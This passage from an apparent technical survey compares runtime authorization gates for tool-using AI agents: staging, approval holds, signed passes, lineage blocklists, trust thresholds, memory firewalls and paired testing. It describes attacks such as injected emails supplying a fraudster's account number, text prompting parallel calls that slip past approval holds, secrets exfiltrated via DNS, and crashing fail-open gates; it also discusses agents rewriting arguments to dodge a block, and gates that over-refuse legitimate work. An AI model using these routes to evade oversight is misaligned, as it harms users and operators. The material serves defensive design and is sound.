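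4. If the check succeeds, it applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent investigating a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks normal, but the message's lineage goes back through the summary to the key. Cordon can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form.

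In the email payment example, the transfer would wait in the outbox while Cordon traced the account number to the assistant's note. Each transaction covers one task, so Cordon would also need the note's stored lineage to find the email from three weeks earlier.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without a defence, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected five more only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before any damage. The researchers wrote both the workflows and the rules, so the result shows that Cordon can catch these kinds of harm but doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

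Over-blocking appeared to be low. On ordinary tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, the agent completed 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed every task in a selection from Terminal-Bench with or without Cordon. But completion rates don't measure how often a person had to intervene. In the 45 risky workflows, a setting that automatically approved everything produced 45 approval requests and raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. A person would take longer to approve them.

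Staging doesn't suit every task. If the assistant needs the bank's confirmation number before it can continue, the payment can't wait until the end. Cordon also can't retract anything it has released or control plugins whose effects it can't observe.

### Verification levels for skills

A third approach is to decide in advance which irreversible calls can skip human review. It applies to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to carry out a procedure, such as paying invoices. Metere argues that a digital signature shows who endorsed a skill but not what the skill does. Every skill therefore starts as unverified, and each irreversible call it causes needs approval.

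| Level | What someone has established | Irreversible calls that skip human review |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about its behaviour | None |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Those on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | Those on the list, with a running check of the log |
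| Formal | A computer has checked a proof of its behaviour | As for tested |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. The operator sets the level before the agent reads any outside text, and neither the agent nor the skill can raise it during a session. Approval at the unverified level comes from a broker, a component that can ask a person, apply a written policy or refuse everything.

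The running check compares a list of the changes that occurred with a list of the changes that the log records as approved and carried out. Each entry consists of an operation and its target. The session passes only when the two lists match, so it fails if a change occurred without approval or if the log records a change that never happened.

The comparison ignores content, so D and S still match if a person approves one line for a file and the agent writes a different line to the same file. The levels also apply to the skill, not the data it uses. A declared invoice-paying skill could make the email payment without asking anyone, because making payments is on its list.

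Metere tested the log check in 27,000 simulated runs. It passed all 5,400 normal runs and caught the fault in all 21,600 runs that contained one. The faults were exactly the four kinds the comparison can detect, so these results confirm that the code works as designed.

A second test used messages from ten families of language models. About half the messages were intended as attacks. The basic system, which also scanned for sensitive data, blocked 76.3% of the intended attacks and no legitimate messages. Adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour raised the share blocked to 80.2% of intended attacks and 0.6% of legitimate messages. Metere attributes the misses to attack messages that contained no real fault. Neither test measured how many approval requests each level would save, although saving requests is the main reason for having levels.

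### What an approval hold guarantees

When a gate asks a person to approve an action, the action should not run until the person answers. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that they often fail to ensure this. If an agent starts two actions in parallel and one triggers an approval request, the framework pauses only that branch. The other action can run during the pause, so a rejection comes too late to stop it.

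Khan found this problem in all five frameworks that request approval before an action. It happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with live models. It didn't occur in ordinary τ-bench tasks, because the models made changes one at a time, but injected text could reliably cause it by getting the model to propose the actions in parallel.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each effect before it happens. It guarantees that:

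- a held effect doesn't run until someone approves it,
- a rejected effect never runs, even if the agent submits it again,
- SoundGate never releases the same effect twice, and
- once someone cancels a run, SoundGate releases none of its later effects.

All four guarantees depend on every effect passing through SoundGate and on stable identifiers. If the agent's software creates a new identifier for each attempt, SoundGate will treat a repeated payment as a new one. An identifier based on the invoice number avoids this.

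A hold applies to the flagged action, not the whole agent. While a payment is on hold, for example, the agent can still read email or prepare other invoices, but anything that depends on the payment must also wait.

SoundGate doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer an approval request. If the approver is on holiday, a payment to a supplier stays on hold indefinitely. Khan accepts this for irreversible actions, because releasing the payment without an answer would defeat the purpose of the hold. But the user may see only that nothing has happened.

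A time limit makes the problem visible, because a small separate program rejects the effect if nobody has decided by a deadline. Khan tested this with a half-second limit. After the deadline, SoundGate refused both a new attempt at the same effect and a late approval. If the timer program fails, the effect stays on hold.

The deadline should leave time to act on the refusal. If a supplier's fee is due on Friday, a hold that expires on Wednesday gives the user two days to find another approver and submit a new request. An expired hold must never lead to automatic approval, because a fraudster could then send the request when nobody is at work.

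### When an earlier approval is still valid

A user might approve a payment on Monday that the assistant should send on Friday. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) examines when a gate can rely on such an approval without asking again. ZeroGate treats an approval as a signed pass that covers one exact action, works once, and expires after a short time. Before the action runs, the gate reconstructs it from the outgoing request and compares it with the pass. Any change, even one that seems safer, requires a new approval, so a pass for a refund of 40 doesn't cover a refund of 30.

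An earlier approval remains a sound basis for the action under six conditions:

1. The approver's decision was correct, and the signature covers every detail that the gate uses.
2. The pass accounts for every fact that could change the decision.
3. The software sends exactly the action that the gate checked.
4. The gate's information about those facts is current.
5. The remaining checks, such as the expiry date and spending limit, are reliable.
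6. The gate marks the pass as used and records its decision in a single step, before it releases the action.

Wang proves that under these conditions

Admit(P, a, t) ⟹ D(a, wₜ) = execute.

Here P is the pass, a is the action, wₜ is the state of the world when the gate checks the pass at time t, and D is the decision that a new review would reach. The implication goes only one way, so the gate may still refuse an action that a new review would allow.

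The fourth condition is difficult to meet. Suppose the supplier reports on Wednesday that someone has broken into its mailbox. If the gate's copy of the blocklist dates from Monday, it still matches the information in the pass, and the gate releases the payment. ZeroGate cannot automatically keep this information current. For a payment on Friday, the gate should recheck the supplier's account and the blocklist just before it sends the money.

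The sixth condition can fail if two offices keep separate lists of used passes, because each could accept a copy of the same pass. An early version of ZeroGate could also accept a pass that expired while it waited for access to its database, because it checked the expiry date before the wait. Wang fixed this by checking the date afterward.

If a crash occurs between the gate's decision and the payment, the pass has been used but the supplier hasn't been paid. The software should then find the saved request, check with the bank that the payment didn't go through, and complete the request. If it asks for a new approval instead, the supplier could be paid twice.

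Approving a write early shortens the last step before it but doesn't reduce the total work. In a test of 4,800 writes to cloud storage, 95% of these last steps with 32 parallel workers finished within 9.8 milliseconds when the pass was ready in advance, compared with 334 milliseconds when the software requested it at that point. But the average time for the whole process rose from about 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, because passes were ready before the software needed them.

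### Missing flags, combined effects and approval fatigue

A call can go unflagged because its description doesn't show what it does. In one of Chen and colleagues' workflows, an agent ran a helper command that looked routine but also added data to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote access to a computer. Nothing in the tool request showed this. Cordon detected it by running the command on the temporary copy and examining the changed files. A gate that can't preview a command should flag it unless the operator has listed that exact command as safe.

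Several reversible steps can also produce an irreversible result. Suppose an agent sets the trash folder to empty itself immediately, then moves a folder of invoices to the trash. The operator can change the setting back, and moving files to the trash is normally reversible, so neither call has a flag, but together they destroy the invoices. To catch this, the gate has to compute the flag from the current settings each time instead of using a stored label for "move to trash".

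The number of files affected can also matter. In another workflow, a cleanup command stayed within a folder the agent was allowed to change but deleted many files. Cordon counted the deletions in the temporary copy and stopped the task because the total exceeded a limit. An agent that deleted a few files in each of many tasks could stay below that limit, so the gate should also keep a total over days or weeks.

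Flagging more calls reduces these risks but gives reviewers more to read. Metere argues that overloaded reviewers approve everything, which makes the approval step meaningless. Khan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Neither measured how quickly reviewers of agent actions become less careful, so operators should measure this themselves, for example by adding harmless test requests that a careful reviewer would reject.

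A reviewer's workload depends on whether the flag covers every deletion or only deletions of certain files. Suppose an assistant deletes 50 files a day, 48 of them scratch files. Flagging every deletion produces 50 approval requests a day, while exempting scratch files reduces that to two. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful deletions never involve scratch files, one request in 1,000 would be harmful under the first policy and one in 40 under the second.

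## Combining the gates into one policy

Each type of gate misses something that another can catch, so a careful builder will use several. The builder must then decide what happens when one gate allows a payment and another denies it.

### Which decision wins

The usual answer is that the strictest decision wins. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, ranks Deny above Approve and Approve above Allow, where Approve means that a person has to agree first. If the gates return decisions d₁ to dₙ, the combined decision is

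d = max(d₁, …, dₙ), where Allow < Hold < Deny.

Taking the maximum across the gates gives the same result whatever order they run in. But many gates stop at the first rule that matches, so the order of the rules determines the outcome. Suppose one rule allows any payment the user requested, and a later rule denies account numbers that come from email. If the user requests a payment and the account number comes from an email, such a gate approves it without checking the later rule.

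Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a plug-in that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies, avoids this by trying all the deny rules first. It then tries "steer" rules, which send the agent guidance instead of a refusal, and finally applies the first matching allow rule. If no rule matches, it denies the call.

Denials also have to come before holds. If the gate requested approval for the email payment before checking the blocklist, the user could approve a payment the company had already forbidden.

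A blocklist can object to an action but can't give permission for one. In a combined policy, only the allowlist should grant anything.

In *UPA*, a specific rule overrides a general one only when both have the same effect, so a narrow Allow can't override a broad Deny. An operator who blocks all inbound email but wants to accept invoice amounts from one supplier has to narrow the blocking rule. This takes more work than adding an allow rule, but it ensures that a careless allow rule can't undo a denial.

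Some systems let a model settle conflicts between policies. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), blocking policies take priority over advisory ones and end the run immediately, but when several policies written in ordinary language match a request, a language model picks one. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) criticises a similar method, which picks the policy closest in meaning to the request, for adding randomness to a decision that should be predictable. The paper also finds that no current approach gives formal guarantees when a soft content policy conflicts with a hard access rule.

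It is better to find conflicts between rules before the gate goes live. *VEPA* (2026) demonstrates a conflict by giving two rules and an example event on which they clash, and calls a policy conflict-free if no two of its rules conflict. A builder can search past payments for such events and decide deliberately how the gate should handle each one.

### How a weighted sum cancels a blocked source

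A builder might prefer to combine all the signals into one score. Suppose a gate weights four signals equally and allows a payment that scores at least 0.70.

| Signal | Weight | Email payment |
|---|---|---|
| No blocked source in the lineage | 0.25 | 0 |
| The user asked for a payment | 0.25 | 1 |
| The company has paid this supplier before | 0.25 | 1 |
| The amount is in the usual range | 0.25 | 1 |
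| **Total** | | **0.75** |

The payment passes even though the account number came from a blocked source. The fraudster didn't have to forge the other three signals, because they are already present for any real supplier with an open invoice.

Giving the blocklist a heavier weight helps, but adding another signal later can undo this. A signal of weight w can stop a payment by itself only if 1 − w is below the limit, so here w has to be above 0.30. Suppose the builder sets it to 0.35, and the email payment fails with 0.65. Later, somebody adds a fifth signal with a weight of 0.25 and divides all the weights by 1.25 to make them add up to 1 again. The blocklist's weight is now 0.28. If the new signal is also favourable, the email payment scores 0.72 and passes, although the blocklist itself hasn't changed.

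Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about read permissions in MAP-Graph, which ranks memories by relevance multiplied by path trust and returns the top five. They remove forbidden memories before ranking because a sufficiently relevant one could outrank permitted memories even with a large penalty. If fewer than five memories were permitted, the system would return a forbidden one under any penalty short of removal. Filtering out everything with low trust is the opposite mistake, because it discards evidence that would be good enough for answering a question.

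Scores are also a poor basis for granting permission. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) describes a system that opens restricted papers to employees whose behaviour resembles a researcher's, using a score threshold of 0.8. If the operator later adds a similar rule for medical professionals, a question about biostatistics could trigger both rules and give access to people neither rule was meant for.

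A gate that stops at the first decisive check should check hard denials first, then trust scores, then permissions. A score can stop an action or send it to a person for review, but an action with a high score still needs an approved source.

### MAP-Graph's four rules

MAP-Graph follows this principle when an agent proposes an action. It calls a memory "affected" if its ancestry contains an untrusted, private or revoked item, and it applies four rules in order:

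1. If the action is high-risk and any supporting memory is affected, return Block.
2. If no supporting memory is left, return Reverify for a medium-risk action and AskUser for a high-risk one.
3. If a supporting memory has a private, revoked or untrusted ancestor, or the agent may not read it, return Block, Redact or Reverify, depending on the risk and the cause.
4. If the highest path trust among the supporting memories is below the limit for the action, return Redact, Reverify or AskUser. Otherwise, return Allow.

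Rule 1 blocks the email payment because the note descends from an untrusted email. The record payment has no affected memory and enough path trust, so rule 4 allows it. If rule 4 came first and its Allow were final, it could allow the fraudulent payment because of a confirmed postal address in the assistant's memory.

The agent also submits its own decision, and the stricter of its decision and the rules' decision applies. The agent can therefore stop an action that the rules would allow, but even if it is misled, it can't release an action that they block.

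### What MAP-Graph's benchmark measured

The test used 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research, split into six groups of 450. Two groups were clean, and the other four involved poisoned memories, private data, revoked permissions and actions with different levels of risk. Every source came with correct labels. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model.

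The error analysis explains the gap between MAP-Graph's success rate of 94.96% (90.22% on clean tasks) and its 72.70% for exact decisions.

| Outcome | Tasks | Counts as success | Counts as exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed decision | 1,963 | Yes | Yes |
| Safe intervention, but not the prescribed one | 601 | Yes | No |
| Needless intervention on a legitimate action | 95 | No | No |
| Harmful action allowed | 41 | No | No |

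Because any safe intervention counts as a success, the 601 tasks in the second row make up the whole gap of 22.26 percentage points.

The gate blocked only 54% of the actions that called for Block. If it asks the user about the email payment instead of blocking it, the benchmark records a success even though the user may approve the fraud.

The scoring rule also rewards a gate that refuses everything. Such a gate would succeed on 64.4% of the tasks, close to the 65.52% of an agent with no memory and no gate. It would make the exact decision on 42.2%, a higher rate than five of Wang and colleagues' seven comparison systems. Its success rate on clean tasks would be zero, so that rate has to be reported alongside the other two.

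The most useful comparison is between MAP-Graph and a gate that checks each memory's own labels but not its ancestry. The simpler gate succeeded on 74.67% of tasks and allowed harmful actions in 20.81%, while MAP-Graph allowed them in 1.52%. The two were about equal on clean tasks. But in a smaller test with the model GLM-4-9B, the simpler gate had the higher success rate, 88.89% against 86.30%.

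### What happens when a part is missing

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of MAP-Graph and repeated the test. The figures show harmful actions as a percentage of all tasks and unauthorised reads as a percentage of observed attempts.

| Version | Success | Exact | Clean success | Harmful actions allowed | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.96 | 72.70 | 90.22 | 1.52 | 0 |
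| No gate before actions | 69.44 | 42.63 | 90.00 | 27.00 | 0 |
| No rules about affected ancestry | 70.67 | 43.15 | 89.22 | 25.41 | 0 |
| No trust propagation | 87.37 | 56.44 | 88.78 | 8.56 | 0 |
| No permission filter | 96.00 | 78.63 | 89.44 | 0.04 | 100 |

The third row is the best evidence for applying hard denials before scores. The version in that row kept the trust threshold but lost the rules that block affected memories, and it allowed almost as many harmful actions as the version with no gate. Scores still helped, since removing trust propagation while keeping the rules raised harmful actions from 1.52% to 8.56%.

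Success on clean tasks hardly changed without the gate. Most failures on these tasks therefore seem to come from the agents' own caution or mistakes, and the gate prevented very little legitimate work in this benchmark.

Removing the permission filter let every observed attempt to read a forbidden memory succeed. Success and exactness both rose because the agents had more information, and only one harmful action got through because the later gate still stopped most misuse. An operator who looked only at final actions would therefore choose this version. For the accounts assistant, it could mean that salary records enter the model's context during an ordinary invoice query, and no later denial can undo that. The read filter therefore has to work at retrieval, and the log has to record reads as well as actions.

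Each version ran only once, on tasks built from templates, so small differences between the rows may be chance.

### PPMF matches trust to risk

PPMF, the memory firewall from Xu and colleagues, assigns every tool call to a risk class and requires a minimum trust level for each class, without using numerical scores.

| Risk class | Examples | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, open a page | External |
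| Navigate | Open a saved workflow | User history |
| Effect | Send an email, delete a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Pay, book | User-confirmed |
| Credential | Change a password | User-confirmed |

For an action a with risk class r, the rule is

allow a if min { trust(m) : m ∈ S(a) } ≥ required(r)

where S(a) is the set of memories that support the action's arguments. The levels have an order but no arithmetic, so three confirmed memories can't outweigh an external one. The email payment fails because its account number has only external support, and the record payment passes. The classes are coarse, though. A payment of €50 needs the same confirmation as one of €50,000, and Xu and colleagues suggest limits on amount and time as an extension.

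In tests of PPMF, a language model summarised outside content into memory, and the agent later acted on that memory. With Qwen2.5-14B as the summariser and no defence, 93.3% of the attacks in 30 synthetic cases succeeded. A filter for suspicious content reduced this to 20.0% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The same gate without recorded provenance also stopped every attack, but it refused all 12 legitimate actions because there was no evidence that anyone had confirmed them.

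The larger tests gave similar results. PPMF stopped all 629 attacks in scenarios based on recorded AgentDojo runs, so the 95% upper limit on the true attack success rate is about 0.5%. These perfect scores depend on correct labels, and the legitimate high-risk actions all carried a recorded confirmation. The tests therefore show that the gate allows high-risk actions that have been confirmed, but not how often a real user would have to confirm one.

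When Xu and colleagues damaged the labels, the type of damage made a large difference.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk classes lowered to Read | 11.2% | 100% |

PPMF treats a missing label as the lowest trust level, so missing labels cause false denials. It has no defence against wrong labels, and attacks succeeded at roughly the rate at which labels were forged. A builder should therefore protect the confirmation record and the list of risk classes at least as carefully as the gate's code.

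Retrieval can cause false denials even with perfect labels. When each case included 20 irrelevant memories and only the top ten results were retrieved, the confirmed memory was often missing, and only 79.4% of legitimate actions went ahead. Retrieving 20 results raised this to 99.0%. The gate should look up the supporting record by its ID instead of relying on the assistant's search.

### AGATE asks about authority and data separately

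*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that independently checks whether an action is authorised and whether the material it carries may cross a boundary, such as the one between a company's files and the internet. In the paper's example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record. The agent is allowed to read the file and update the record, but the value is a secret key, and whoever controls the domain can read it once it is in the record.

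AGATE's authority check first looks for an explicit denial, which overrides any grant, and then for a grant that covers the request. A person's approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A payment approval should allow only one use, although AGATE does require approval again when it recognises a repeated action. If no grant covers the request, the operator's general permission for the tool is enough. Without that permission, the action needs approval. Grants come only from the operator or the host software, so a note claiming that the user has approved all future refunds does not count as one.

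For the data check, AGATE stores fingerprints of the text the agent reads and compares them with the fields a tool call would send out. It makes this comparison even when the agent has a grant to use the tool.

In tests across 12 business scenarios, changing the operator's list of permitted tools changed which of the two checks issued most of the denials. With 22 tools on the list, data rules produced 23 of the 28 denials and authority rules produced five. With an empty list, authority rules produced 11 of the 19 denials. One attack can cause several denials, so these figures don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented.

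Comparing text can block legitimate actions. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios contained denials, for a total of eight. Five occurred because the agent legitimately reused text it had read, and two because of a mistaken match on a file name. The eighth was correct under the configured rule. The record payment could be denied in the same way, since its account number also appears in a file the assistant has read. To prevent this, the operator would have to declare that supplier records may go to the bank.

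Text comparison also misses rewritten text. In one scenario, AGATE blocked a call to permanently delete emails because its arguments matched untrusted content. The agent rewrote the arguments, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. Lineage links to the source would survive such a rewrite if the runtime recorded them correctly.

PPMF and AGATE cover different risks. PPMF checks whether a source has enough authority to direct an action, but a trusted source can still contain secrets. If the user confirms an email's recipient and the assistant pastes salary data from the company's own records into the message, every source may have high trust, but AGATE's data check could still stop the message. PPMF's rule suits payments better because it depends on who confirmed the account and allows a confirmed number to be reused.

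### When the gate itself fails

The policy must specify what happens when no rule covers an action or when the gate's own code crashes. Failing closed means denying the action, and failing open means allowing it.

Maloyan and Namiot specify a provenance gate that fails closed. Its fixed list of action types covers anything whose effects leave the agent's process, outlast the session or change something that others will later read. The gate denies any state-changing action that is not on the list. It allows a listed action only if the action's lineage is complete and either every source is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action.

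Each refusal has a named reason, such as an unclassified action, a missing source or an expired approval. The policy blocks unlisted actions because they could do anything. If a new plug-in adds a tool for changing bank mandates, the first attempt to use it fails, and the operator learns that the tool needs a rule.

Maloyan and Namiot haven't measured how much useful work the gate would stop. Label creep could make the gate stop a lot of it, because the lineage includes everything that has been in the model's context during the session.

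The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* check an airline's booking rules to help the agent finish customers' requests correctly. They fail open when they crash, so that a programming error doesn't stop legitimate work. With four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

The worry about faulty gates is well founded. In an audit, a gate that checks baggage changes fired 42 times and was right only twice, while a gate that checks whether a booking may be cancelled fired 161 times and was right every time. Failing open wouldn't have prevented the baggage gate's 40 mistakes, because it helps only when a gate's code stops with an error, and this gate ran normally and returned the wrong answer.

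If a gate lets actions through when it crashes, an attacker can get past the gate by crashing it. For example, if a malformed invoice can crash the gate, a fraudster can attach one to an email and make a payment pass unchecked.

The cost rule for trust thresholds also applies here. It required a probability above 99% that the €10,000 payment was legitimate, and the crash itself may be a sign of an attack. For a draft that the user will read before sending, a mistake does almost no harm.

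The choice should therefore depend on the action. For example, in one of AGATE's configurations, tools that the operator has explicitly allowed can still run after a failure, and all others stop. Strands Agents lets the operator choose whether an error in the gate raises an exception, denies the call or lets it proceed, and raises an exception by default. The list of actions that may proceed should be fixed in advance, because the code that checks whether a call is reversible may itself have crashed.

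### A combined policy

The following policy uses all four families. It applies after the read filter, which has already removed any memory the assistant may not see.

```
decide(action):
    rule = RULES[action.type]
    if rule is missing or an argument has no entry in rule:
        return DENY "unclassified"
    if rule.sends_data_out and action contains restricted data:
        return DENY "restricted data"

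    holds = []
    for arg in rule.protected_arguments:
        if lineage(arg) is empty or cut:
            return DENY "missing lineage"
        if lineage(arg) has a source blocked for arg:       # blocklist
            return DENY "blocked source"
        if trust(arg) < rule.deny_below:                    # threshold
            return DENY "low trust"
        if trust(arg) < rule.allow_from:
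            add "uncertain trust" to holds
        if lineage(arg) has no source approved for arg:     # allowlist
            return DENY "no approved source"

    if irreversible(action, current_state):                 # flag
        add "irreversible" to holds
    if holds is not empty and no valid approval covers action and holds:
        return HOLD holds
    return ALLOW

gate(action):
    try:
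        return decide(action)
    on error or timeout:
        log the error
        if action.type is in ALLOW_IF_GATE_FAILS: return ALLOW
        return DENY "gate failure"
```

`lineage(arg)` checks that the stored item the call cites for the value contains that value, then traces back from that item. It stops at a valid endorsement, which it treats as an original source. `trust(arg)` is the lowest score in that lineage.

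A low trust score can add a hold, but the gate checks every argument for a reason to deny before it requests approval. An approval can clear the holds it was given for but never a denial.

For payments, suppose `deny_below` is 0.60 and `allow_from` is 0.85. Inbound email is on the blocklist for account numbers, which can come only from a supplier record that the user confirmed. In the third action, the assistant saves a draft reply to the supplier's email.

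| Check | Email payment | Record payment | Draft reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Blocklist | Deny: the account number came from an email | No objection | No protected arguments |
| Trust threshold | Not reached (0.4 would fail) | 1.0, no objection | No protected arguments |
| Allowlist | Not reached (no confirmed record) | Confirmed record | No protected arguments |
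| Irreversible flag | Not reached (would hold) | Hold | No flag: the user can delete a draft |
| **Decision** | **Deny** | **Hold, then allow once the user approves** | **Allow** |

The user can approve the monthly fee in advance so that the record payment goes ahead without a pause. The draft may quote the fraudster's account number, but it harms nobody while it stays in the mailbox. If the assistant later proposes to send the draft, the policy treats that as a different type of action, includes the recipient among the protected arguments, and checks for restricted data.

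The email payment would fail the blocklist, threshold and allowlist checks, and the irreversible-action flag would hold it. But the first three checks all rely on the same lineage records. If a faulty connector labelled the fraudster's email as a confirmation from the user, all three would accept the account number, and only the flag would stop the payment. The approval screen takes its explanation from the same records, so it would describe the account as confirmed. It should therefore also use the bank's own payment history to show whether the company has paid this account before.

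## Testing a gate and watching it in use

A gate that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of attacks. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), studies almost always leave out the false denial rate on legitimate tasks. A builder can measure both false denials and false approvals by testing every forbidden action alongside a similar legitimate one.

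### Testing actions in pairs

Zhang and colleagues developed this method in *Deny Without Disabling* and call it authorization-paired evaluation. Each pair consists of a prohibited action and a legitimate one that the task requires. D is 1 if the prohibited action runs, and A is 1 if the legitimate action completes. The score for the pair is

C = (1 − D)A

The pair therefore succeeds only if both outcomes are right. The tester must calculate C for each pair before averaging. Suppose a gate refuses everything in half of the pairs and allows everything in the other half. It stops 50% of the prohibited actions and allows 50% of the legitimate ones, but C is zero for every pair because the gate treated both actions in the pair the same way.

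A tester can build a pair by running the same action twice with opposite permissions. For example, the accounts assistant could pay the same account number once with the user's confirmation in the lineage and once with only the supplier's email. The tester can also put both actions in one session, like the email payment and the record payment, to see whether the gate can separate them when the note and the supplier record are both in the model's context.

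In the main experiment, each of 32 scenarios contained two similar protected values, one the agent had to send and one it had to withhold. An attacker model that knew the defence could revise its text up to 24 times. The table gives results for two kinds of attack, with 576 runs each.

| Review before sending | Prohibited value withheld | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for sensitive content | 88.5% and 87.8% | 0% and 0% |
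| Also knows which value the agent may send | 97.2% and 97.9% | 96.5% and 97.0% |
| Also has code that deletes the prohibited value | 100% and 100% | 99.5% and 99.7% |

The simplest review never got a whole pair right, but a test of attacks alone would have scored it at about 88%. The 100% figures cover only exact copies of the value, so a reworded version might still have got out.

Pairs also show whether an extra check blocks legitimate actions. In another test, the policy changed while the agents were working. Agents that reread the current policy completed all 120 legitimate actions and carried out one prohibited action. Adding a check on the policy's version stopped the prohibited action but also blocked 37 of the legitimate ones.

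Zhang and colleagues also divided protected records among several agents and ran identical proposals through two checks. The check that read each message separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while the check that read all the messages together let through none. Both checks allowed 459 of 480 legitimate actions. A payment gate that reads notes one at a time could miss an account number split across two emails.

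Combined review could identify a record in all 168 runs when seven agents each held part of it. With 15 agents, it failed in 19 runs, and the prohibited action went ahead in all 19. A test should therefore vary the number of sources behind an action as well as the number of steps.

### A test procedure

The following procedure applies the method to a lineage gate:

1. Choose a forbidden action and write a legitimate twin with the same tool, wording and amount. Change only who authorised it or where one value came from.
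2. Make versions of the pair with the deciding source at every distance from one step back to one step beyond the retained depth.
3. Run the agent without a gate to confirm that it carries out the forbidden action.
4. Save the proposed calls with their lineage, and replay the same calls through each gate.
5. Run the agent again with the gate in place to see whether it can finish its task.
6. Count false allowances, false denials and holds separately for each family of gate and each distance.

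Without the third step, a gate can get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent carried out the target action in only one of 32 runs without a gate, so the test could provide almost no evidence about whether a gate prevents that action.

Replaying saved calls keeps differences between model runs from affecting the comparison. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* to compare guards that check for changes since the agent last read a record. They paired each dangerous change, such as a failed validation, with a harmless one, such as an update to an audit field. In a scripted database test, three guards prevented every unsafe write that their rules covered. But the one that reacted to any change also blocked 100% of the actions after harmless changes, and the one that compared record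 versions blocked 80%. The third, which rechecked the safety conditions themselves, blocked none.

The live run shows effects that a replay can't. In 24 scenarios based on AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues' agent carried out the target action 21 times without a gate and never with one. The number of completed tasks rose from nine to 21 with the gate, mainly because the benchmark fails a task if the agent also makes an unauthorised change. The number of scenarios in which the agent made the exact legitimate call prescribed by the test stayed at five.

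The tester should report results separately for each distance because an average can hide where a gate fails. Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs of payments at each distance, with one payment in each pair based on an email and the other on a confirmed record. The blocklist and allowlist each check three steps of lineage, and the allowlist requires one confirmed source. The trust score starts at 1.0 for a confirmed record and 0.4 for an email, falls by 10% at each step, and must be at least 0.60 for the payment to pass.

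| Family | Source 2 steps back | 4 steps back | 6 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold | No errors | No errors | 100 false denials |
| Lineage blocklist | No errors | 100 false allowances | 100 false allowances |
| Lineage allowlist | No errors | 100 false denials | 100 false denials |
| Irreversible-action flag | 200 holds | 200 holds | 200 holds |

### Putting deliberate faults in the gate

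A gate can pass every test because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing checks for this by introducing one deliberate fault at a time into the gate and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, the tests miss that fault.

In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing introduced 50 faults into the command gate, and the tests detected 46. They missed three because they had no cases for one privileged command, overlapping protected folders, and a declared path that leads to its target through a link. They missed the fourth because of a file on the test machine. Deleting that file raised the detection rate from 92% to 94%, so a tester should restore the same starting state before each run.

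Checking only the gate's decisions can miss faults in how it reached them. In an earlier round, six changes to the gate's stated reasons went undetected, and Jing caught five of them by also testing the reasons. A gate that has lost all its lineage records would still deny the email payment, so the test should require the reason "blocked source" and fail if the gate returns "missing lineage".

For the accounts assistant, useful faults include:

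- reading three steps of lineage instead of eight
- dropping one parent of a merged note
- using the highest trust score in a lineage instead of the lowest
- ignoring the expiry date of an approval
- treating an unlabelled item as trusted

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) pairs each fault with a small example that exposes it and with the reason the gate should give. It doesn't count faults that only break a record's outer hash, because any integrity check would catch them, so they don't test the policy.

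An existing fault can also hide a new one. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which tests access policies, detected 915 of 918 deliberate faults in its final run. The other three affected rules that were already wrong. The gate should therefore pass all its ordinary tests before mutation testing begins.

### What one action can't show

Jing's gate prevented all 25 harmful executions without blocking a harmless program. When the gate also stopped every command that called for a person's approval, it blocked all eight harmless programs in the test and prevented no further harm. The approval requests came from comments and other text that the test generator had added around the real commands. Removing that text before the check let the harmless programs run again.

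The gate checks each command separately, so it doesn't account for settings changed by earlier commands. The test set should therefore include sequences in which every step looks acceptable, such as a large payment split into ten that are each below the approval limit. The gate also covers only files and programs, so it can't assess what a network request does on other systems.

### Why most denials can be wrong

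Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The gate catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly denies 2% of the legitimate ones.

| Actions per day | Denied | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 legitimate | 199.8 | 9,790.2 |

Only 9.5 of the 209.3 denials, or 4.5%, are correct. Catching every harmful action would raise this share only to 4.8%, because legitimate actions are far more numerous and account for almost all the denials. For half of the denials to be correct, the false denial rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At two minutes each, reviewing a day's denials would take one person seven hours.

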